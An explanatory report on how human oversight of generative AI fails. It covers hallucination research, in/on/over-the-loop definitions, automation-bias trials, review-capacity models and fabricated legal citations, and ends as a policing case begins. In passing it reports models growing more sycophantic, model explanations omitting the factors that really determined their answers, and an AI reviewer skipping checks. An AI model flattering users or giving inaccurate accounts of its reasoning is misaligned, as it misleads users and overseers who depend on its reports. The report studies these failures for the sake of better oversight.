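# Harm from Generative AI Under Human Oversight: What Is Happening Now and What More Capable Systems Could Do

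## What counts as generative AI, human oversight and harm

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and then produces new text, images, audio, video or code on request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, the kind that produces text. Human oversight is any arrangement in which people check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Such oversight has become a standard response to worries about AI. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots ask users to check the answers.

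Human-rights groups and other critics argue that human oversight already fails, because people are harmed even when somebody has reviewed a generative AI system's output or approved its use. They expect more capable systems to do more harm unless governments regulate them. Companies, some governments and sceptical researchers dispute parts of that argument, and much of the dispute depends on what "generative AI", "human oversight" and "harm" cover.

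Discussions of generative AI sometimes include harms from other kinds of AI. When GPT-4 was new, the digital-rights organisation Access Now published an explainer on generative AI that listed harms AI was already causing. The list included software that wrongly flagged welfare claimants as fraudsters and software that reinforced discriminatory policing. Such systems mostly classify or score people rather than generate content. These cases are part of the history of the debate about AI harm, but they are weak evidence about chatbots. Decision-support systems, which recommend a course of action while a person formally decides, may or may not be generative.

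### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. This process doesn't include looking up information unless the developer has connected the model to a search engine or a database.

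The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. In post-training, the developer adjusts those numbers again, often using ratings from people who compare answers, so that the model follows instructions and avoids certain content. Image generators typically start from random noise and remove it step by step until they are left with a picture that fits the prompt. For both text and image models, pretraining favours output that resembles the training data, which can include false sentences that resemble it as closely as true ones do.

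A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a falsehood that a model presents as fact. In an early case, Access Now staff asked ChatGPT for the organisation's most relevant publications on AI. It listed five plausible titles, but only one existed.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a mathematical account of how this happens. They start from an easier task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors, from a pile that holds equal shares of both. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that generating is harder than sorting:

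error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. For example, a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model that has not stored the birthday cannot tell which date is right and will often give a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

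Post-training could fix this by teaching models to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage that answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by declining, and developers tune their models to score well. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a reply only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates.

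*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations alongside this one. The first is that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over accuracy. The second is that no language model can be free of fabrication on every possible input, which Xu and colleagues proved in 2024. This proof is less discouraging than it sounds because it counts any mismatch between the model and the truth as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always declines to answer makes no errors. Larger models also have fairly reliable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Developers can therefore reduce falsehoods by having models answer fewer questions.

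Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 4% means that it states one or two falsehoods, and a rate of 50% means that it states twenty. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%, which suggests that a model can achieve a good rate without much knowledge by declining to answer.

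*AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, a Russian press report by Vladimir Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford re-test of weaknesses that earlier papers had found in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, and the newest models hardly ever cited works that do not exist. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Evidence about fabrication from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to current models, and a drop in fabrication does not mean that every other fault is shrinking.

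### Where a person can stand

The developer, the company that builds the model, employs testers who try to provoke harmful output before release, and reviewers who rate answers or label dangerous material so that filters can catch it. These people can change the product for everyone, but they work before a given conversation or document exists.

The next party is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product, office or service. It may require a professional to sign off each output. That professional sees the actual case and can reject the output, so this is the role most people have in mind when they hear that a human remains in control.

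Commercial chatbot providers warn in small print that their systems can make mistakes and recommend checking important information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this leaves much of the oversight to users. In a private conversation, the person checking the answers is also the person at risk. Someone who asks a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer is also badly placed to spot a wrong one.

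Platform moderators usually see a fake picture or fraudulent advertisement after someone has posted it, often following a complaint. Courts and regulators act even later. They can order compensation, fine a company or take a product off the market, and the prospect of such action may make developers and deployers more careful beforehand.

Not all of this counts as oversight in the stricter sense that researchers use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns named people to the task, trains them, and gives them the means to monitor a system and intervene. A disclaimer under a chat window does not meet that definition. The paper also calls for several layers of oversight, with one person correcting single outputs as they appear, another watching for patterns over weeks, and a third enforcing legal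 and contractual duties. Someone needs to watch for patterns because a radiologist who corrects one report may not learn that the same error has appeared in forty others.

### In, on and over the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" has at least three origins. In aviation it meant an operator who prevents accidents, in the debate on autonomous weapons it meant a person who authorises the use of force, and in machine learning it meant someone who supplies labels and corrections for training. Current usage mixes these meanings. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes the clearest available definitions, which define the terms by cause and effect.

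A human is **in the loop** if the system cannot produce its decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate. A human is **on the loop** if the system proceeds by default and the person can stop or change what it does, like a switch. Software that acts only after somebody approves has a human in the loop, while software that acts after ten seconds unless somebody vetoes it has a human on the loop. If the person is distracted, the action goes ahead only in the second case.

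**Over the loop** is the least settled of these terms. It generally refers to people who decide whether to use a system, for what purpose and within which limits, but who don't handle individual outputs. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human in command" for a similar role, following definitions that the EU published in 2019. Baum and Laux treat setting limits in advance as a special form of being on the loop. One of their examples, a self-driving car, includes all these roles. The driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may override the route (on the loop). Emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, so people can control it only by setting its sensitivity beforehand (over the loop).

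Sources disagree about which arrangement protects people better. *AI and Human Oversight* recommends a human in the loop for high-risk and medium-risk uses and a human on the loop for low-risk ones, and many policies rank the two the same way. Baum and Laux reject the idea that requiring human approval is safer in itself. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, but judges none of them, is in the loop and oversees nothing, while a well-prepared person who can stop the system may prevent more harm. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), goes further and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" should reassure nobody. It uses "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean language that uses the loop to put a system in the best possible light. Baum and Laux have the stronger argument, at least as far as the definitions go, because a person's place in the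 process determines what they could do in principle, and whether they can do it in practice is a separate question of fact.

The step a person approves also matters. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An ordinary chatbot only produces text, and a person does the rest. An AI agent, a generative system that carries out a series of actions with software tools, can perform all four steps, and a person who approved the plan may never see its execution.

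### Harm in human-rights terms

Critics of AI apply the word "harm" to anything from a wrong answer to a death. Human-rights standards offer a narrower measure. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) defines an adverse human rights impact as one that occurs when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. A chatbot's false statement has such an impact if it causes someone to lose their home, but not if it merely gives the wrong date for a battle.

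That guide explains the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), which Ruggie drew up as a UN special representative and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles rest on states' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims' access to remedy. They do not legally bind companies, though they restate some duties that already bind states.

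Their terms for a company's involvement in harm suit AI well, because one product is usually the work of several firms. A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use whatever influence it has over the other companies involved. A company that does neither may still be directly linked to the harm by its product or service through a business relationship. It should then try to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if it has no influence. Much of the argument about developers is over which of these descriptions fits a firm whose customer misused its model.

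Ruggie also asks companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of assessing their effects on people, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting them. This process focuses on risk to the people affected, which can differ greatly from risk to the company. The severity of an impact depends on how grave it is, how many people it reaches, and whether they can be restored to their earlier position. Ordinary risk assessment weighs severity against probability, but the UN guide gives severity the greater weight. This explains part of the disagreement over future AI, since a reader of the Principles may treat an unlikely but irreversible harm as urgent where an economist would discount it.

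The UN human rights office applied this framework to generative AI through B-Tech, its project on technology companies. Its 2024 taxonomy of risks starts from rights recognised in treaties and lists ways generative AI can interfere with each. These include privacy, equality before the law, freedom from physical and psychological harm, freedom of expression, the right to work and the rights of the child. B-Tech addresses suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, firms that build systems and firms that operate them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*. The taxonomy sorts harms without estimating how common they are. In an interview for UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, the office cautioned that the effects depend on the tool, the sector and the state of the rule of law in the country.

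### What "unregulated" can mean

AI is seldom unregulated in the sense that no law applies to it. For example, Italy's data protection authority temporarily suspended access to ChatGPT while it investigated the product under the EU's general privacy law, which has no rules specific to chatbots.

The speaker may instead mean that no legislature has passed a law specifically for AI. This is true in some places but not others, and older laws on privacy, fraud, discrimination or defective products may already cover the case. Or they may mean that a suitable law exists but nobody enforces it. Ruggie, writing about business in general, called failure to enforce existing laws "often a significant legal gap", and separately urged states to check whether those laws still cover what companies now do. These problems need different remedies, because a new statute does little if the regulator lacks staff,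 and hiring more staff doesn't help if no law imposes the duty.

### Three tests for any case

Reports of harm from AI become easier to compare if one puts the same questions to each of them.

1. Would the harm have happened without the AI? This is the counterfactual test.
2. Was a person placed to stop it, with the time, the information and the authority to do so?
3. Would a feasible rule have changed the outcome?

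In a hypothetical case, a city's housing office uses a language model to summarise applications for emergency rent aid. A caseworker must approve every refusal. One summary states that the tenant never returned an income form, although the form is on page 11 of the file. The caseworker has ninety refusals to review that day, with about five minutes for each, and a screen that shows only the summaries. The caseworker approves the refusal, and the tenant loses her flat.

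On the first test, the office replies that clerks also made mistakes when they wrote the summaries. If an audit had found serious errors in 3% of the clerks' summaries and 1% of the model's, the office could say that fewer tenants now lose aid by mistake. The tenant could still say that she lost the flat because of a fabrication, since a clerk would very probably have found the form. Both would be right, because the office is asking about the total number of mistakes and she is asking about her own case. Public arguments about AI often switch between these two questions.

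The office fails the second test. The caseworker was in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition and had full authority to refuse, but had neither the file nor the time to read it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, may also have contributed, but the office fails the test regardless, because even a suspicious caseworker had nothing on the screen to check the summary against.

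As for the third, a rule that a human must approve each refusal would have changed nothing, because the office already had that rule. Requiring every stated ground to link to the page it comes from would have given the caseworker a chance to check the grounds. A letter giving the tenant the reasons and a week to answer would also have helped, and neither measure costs much. If the city's ordinary administrative law already required such a letter, the model was already regulated, and the tenant's complaint is that nobody enforced the requirement.

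## Why people who check AI output miss its errors

The number of errors that get past human reviewers depends on how much a system produces, how often it is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewers overlook. If every uncaught error does about the same damage, then

harm = outputs × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency uses a language model to write 100,000 case summaries a year. Serious errors appear in 2% of them, and reviewers miss 30% of those errors, so 600 wrong summaries go into the files. The agency then switches to a better model, which makes serious errors in only 1% of summaries, and has it write ten times as many. The reviewers now have less time for each summary and trust the model more, so they miss 50% of the errors, and 5,000 wrong summaries get through. At the old volume, 500 would have got through, so the increase comes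 from the added volume. Any growth in output above 20% would have let through more wrong summaries than before.

Developers can measure a model's error rate before release. The share of errors that people miss depends on who uses the model and the conditions they work in. Researchers have studied this share mostly in medicine.

### Deferring to the machine

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest measured effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong.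 For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and the 30% error rate among the last 40 would be high for a medical product. The results therefore show how far readers will follow advice they trust, but they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in hospitals.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, found a smaller effect in the same direction. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In 2025 each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning,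 against 84.9% for the group with sound advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Because half of the recommendations given to the lower-scoring group were sound, the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than the average suggests. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

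Pathologists did much better when errors were closer to their likely frequency in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, put the rate of automation bias in its purest form at about 7%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial of a medical chatbot, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is only indirect evidence that the physicians would have caught a mistake.

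In hiring, the AI errors that matter most may be hard to recognise as errors. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Without advice, participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two. With a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked the CVs, the figure was 75%, and with that bias reversed it was 25%. In some conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards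 them.

The researchers had matched the qualified candidates for quality, so participants who followed the AI did not get a weaker candidate and had no incompetent choice to catch. The experiment measures how easily advice sways a choice between equally good candidates. The finding is still serious, because discrimination can occur in such choices, and a manager filling one vacancy can't see a pattern that appears only across hundreds. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't adequately address this problem.

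More time and better access to sources may not be enough for people to catch AI errors either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on medicine, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants guessed, questioned a chatbot and answered again, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

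In a second study, 106 freelancers saw an AI answer to each of 48 such questions and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". After their research they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. A bonus of $15 per correct answer, offered to later recruits, did not remove this effect. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People who find that several claims in an answer are true may become more confident in its conclusion even though the mistake is elsewhere. The freelancers scored 73% or 74% on average, depending on whether they also received AI-written research tips. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106. Newer models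 are wrong less often than the 2023 models used in the study, but the bias is in the people who read the answers.

### More output than people can read

A model can write a literature review in moments. Checking it may mean reading the original sources, repeating an analysis or consulting another expert. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that this takes time even when the review is sound. Better models can help with checking, but they also produce more material to check and lead people to work in fields they know less well.

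*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) puts the constraint in a formula:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human workload)

Here m is the share of checking that software can do at any volume. If m is 20% and the staff can check half of the rest, the office checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, of its output. If the volume doubles and the office hires nobody, that share falls to 40%.

Overloaded reviewers may also become less willing to look at doubtful cases. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who open a draft only if its apparent risk exceeds a threshold. In one calibration, a busier queue raises that threshold from about 11% to 33%, even though risky drafts have become more common. This is a mathematical result that nobody has observed in a real office. Workers do describe something similar, though. One team in the research exercise described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*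 (2026) said it had "no time to consume AI generated results". Another team stopped using AI to design its experiment, the one stage where it could not have recovered from a mistake. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review code, most respondents said submissions were increasing, and 26% called low-effort AI-written code from newcomers a major problem.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure aligned more closely with the AI's wrong answers, but they did not show automation bias more often. The study had few cases of automation bias, so it may have missed an effect on frequency.

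### Explanations, citations and omissions

A reviewer who can't repeat an AI's work can't rely on its stated reasons to check the answer. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a language model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer. They cite experiments in which a model's stated reasoning often left out the factors that had determined its conclusion. A police officer reading an AI-written risk assessment therefore can't tell whether the reasons given are the ones that produced the assessment. Visual explanations also fell short in a study of clinicians summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), where biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy and the explanations did not eliminate the loss.

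Citations look more promising because a reader can follow them to a source the model did not write. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that retrieves medical documents and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the system's answers and sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

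Physicians who started out right were more likely to switch to the system's wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported the system. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, a citation helps only if the reader correctly judges what the source supports.

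Readers who check an AI report's citations can still miss what the report leaves out. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second finding that could be life-threatening. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. One flagship model in the wider study mostly avoided this failure. A clinician who reads a report that omits the second finding has no false sentence to correct, and may also overlook the finding while focused on the nodule. In an older experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized image of a gorilla that had been added to it.

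### Errors too rare to keep anyone alert

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It suggests that as models improve and make fewer errors, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Few experiments with language models can test this, because researchers usually plant errors in a quarter to a half of the cases to get enough data.

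Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a reason to expect the same pattern even from a perfectly rational reviewer. In Lijo's model, longer checking finds more errors, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Checking pays only while the error rate is above a threshold:

threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an uncaught error − cost of repairing a caught one)

Suppose an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to undo if it is missed. The threshold is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. For any model with an error rate above that, the ideal amount of checking leaves an uncaught error in 0.85% of outputs. If the model errs 2% of the time, the reviewer should spend about four minutes on each output and will miss 42% of the errors. If it errs 1% of the time, the reviewer should spend less than a minute and will miss 85%. The better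 model saves time, but the same share of the finished work contains errors, so ten times the output means ten times the uncaught errors. That share falls only when the model's error rate drops below the threshold, and the rational reviewer then stops checking altogether.

Real reviewers also have to guess how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can let through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by another model. Lijo had put a wrong figure into 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the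 mistake, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but it is relevant to firms that replace human reviewers with AI.

### Loss of skill and lack of authority

If people stop practising a task because AI does it, they may lose the knowledge they need to check the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than experts do, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use models as answer engines may never learn to generate their own diagnoses. That warning rests largely on opinion pieces and surveys, however, and the experiments described above compared novices with experts at one point in time and did not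 follow anyone over years of AI use. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible cause of missed errors, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

A skilled reviewer may spot an error and still be unable to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An office could do this even while allowing staff to reject outputs, by setting a daily quota that leaves no time for rejections or by requiring a written justification only from those who overrule the software. Participants in the experiments above could disagree with the AI without consequences for their jobs. In this respect, laboratory results probably understate how often employees let errors through.

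### Whether speed and review are compatible

Relins and Birks, who write about British policing, argue that an organisation can't have both the productivity of general-purpose AI and real human review of the AI's work. By general-purpose AI they mean systems built on language models that a user can prompt to do almost any task.

Relins and Birks compare language models with older, narrower systems. Face-matching software returns a score with a known error rate, and an officer adds context that the software lacks without having to repeat its work. A language model that summarises a case file, by contrast, does the officer's own analysis. To find an error in the summary, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the summary wasn't needed, or do the work that the summary was meant to save. A police force therefore saves time only to the extent that it relaxes review.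 Relins and Birks recommend that forces pause operational use of these models until researchers have methods and evidence to judge them on specific police tasks.

People can often recognise a good answer faster than they can produce one, which weakens the claim that finding an error means redoing the analysis. On one set of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review somebody else's. Lijo calculates from these figures that an office which reviewed every GPT-5 draft would work between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast as one without AI. The lower figure assumes that an expert redoes every draft not rated better than human work, and the upper one that faulty drafts take no time to fix. Unless review became faster, even a perfect model that answered instantly could not make the office more than 3.7 times as fast.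 That is far below the "roughly 100x faster" in OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, but it is more than Relins and Birks allow.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error, but the experiments show that they don't. Some of the time organisations save is time they didn't spend finding errors. Lijo's reanalysis of Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of consultants quantifies this. On a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if finding and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes. On tasks that suited the model, though, consultants with AI were 25% faster and did better work, which is hard to explain with Relins and Birks' argument.

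The argument holds best for the work that worries Relins and Birks most. A summary of a long file can omit the one fact that matters, and a reviewer can rule that out only by reading the file. The argument holds less well for claims that a reader can check one at a time. A clerk can look up whether a cited judgment exists without being able to write the legal brief, and an accountant can compare a figure with the published statement in a minute or two. In software, automated tests make some checks almost effortless, although Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was often unfit for use.

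An office could also check heavily at first and then less. In Lijo's example, the office would have to audit 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85% and stop reviewing them. Relins and Birks would reply that nobody can count errors in open-ended prose without a settled standard of what is correct. That objection is reasonable for a risk assessment or a summary of intelligence, but it doesn't apply to a list of dates or a table of payments.

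### Designs that help reviewers catch errors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the most direct evidence that design can help. In this trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained a planted error. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the scores of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic lights. Physicians might also come to trust a green light too much, particularly if the three other models share ChatGPT's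 mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues showed people the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but brought no clear gain overall. Shin had a second, independent model look for anything important that the first had left out, and in a small test of 24 cases it restored every missing finding. Neither method requires the reviewer to redo the work. Lijo's model gives a general reason to prefer such aids, because it predicts that reviewers miss fewer errors when errors are quicker to find, whereas a more accurate AI mainly shortens the working day until its errors are very rare.

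Review can also make results worse when the model is better than the people checking it, because they sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones, as they did in Recchia and colleagues' first study. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 randomised trial found that physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, but physicians using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. In such work, rereading everything may add little, but a reviewer can add more if they have information the model wasn't given, such as what the patient said in the corridor.

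General warnings seem to be the least useful measure. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Lijo told the AI reviewer to treat any claim about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified but did not check anything.

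## Fabrications approved by lawyers, police and doctors

Lawyers, police officers and doctors sign documents that other people act on. If a model puts a false statement into such a document, the signer is usually the first person who could catch it, though an opponent, a judge, a committee or a patient may have a chance to catch it later. The documented cases differ in how far the false statement got and what consequences it had.

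### Invented precedents in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for failing to check the citations and then defending them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

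The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database started in 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from rulings. A case normally qualifies only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on fabricated material, although he includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The count therefore excludes false citations that no court noticed. It is also skewed towards the United States, where court records are easier to search. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed were American (Vaquill, 2026).

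Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The fourth-quarter figure will probably rise, because rulings can take weeks to reach the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 dated to the fourth quarter, so some of the additions came from earlier quarters. This delay has less effect on the decline over the first three quarters.

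Nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write, so the share that go wrong is unknown, but it is almost certainly small. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI at work, and a few hundred rulings a quarter worldwide is not many. Charlotin himself says there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

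National counts vary with the method. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker, which covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases, reached 100 cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

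Most of the people in Charlotin's database represent themselves. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs. The AI's fabrications were not necessarily the reason the litigant lost. In an Australian appeal from the same year, the court found that the grounds had no merit, even apart from the fictitious authorities.

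Lawyers' mistakes can also harm their clients. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute lost their California lawyer when a federal judge barred him from representing them after he relied on fictitious citations in three filings. The lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

In these cases, opponents or judges caught the false citations before any ruling relied on them. But in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a woman's divorce in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge could have looked up both cases before signing it. The woman had to appeal, and in 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected generative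 AI but did not establish that the lawyer had used it.

Looking up citations is an effective way to catch invented cases, but it is much less effective at catching false descriptions of real ones. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Checking only that the cases existed would not have revealed these errors.

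Specialist products reduce fabrications but don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found fabrications in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that retrieve real documents before writing. Those rates are for older tools, and they measure fabrications in answers, most of which a lawyer would never have filed.

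A lawyer may cite an AI fabrication without setting out to use AI. In a case that troubled the High Court in London, a senior lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a precedent that did not exist. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an ordinary internet search. A lawyer in that position could easily break a rule on disclosing AI use by accident, but a rule that lawyers must read every judgment they cite would cover the case.

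### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the ground. The city's Safety Advisory Group had decided on 16 October to exclude them, as West Midlands Police had recommended. Official documents published in 2026 show how AI-generated claims moved through the planning for the match.

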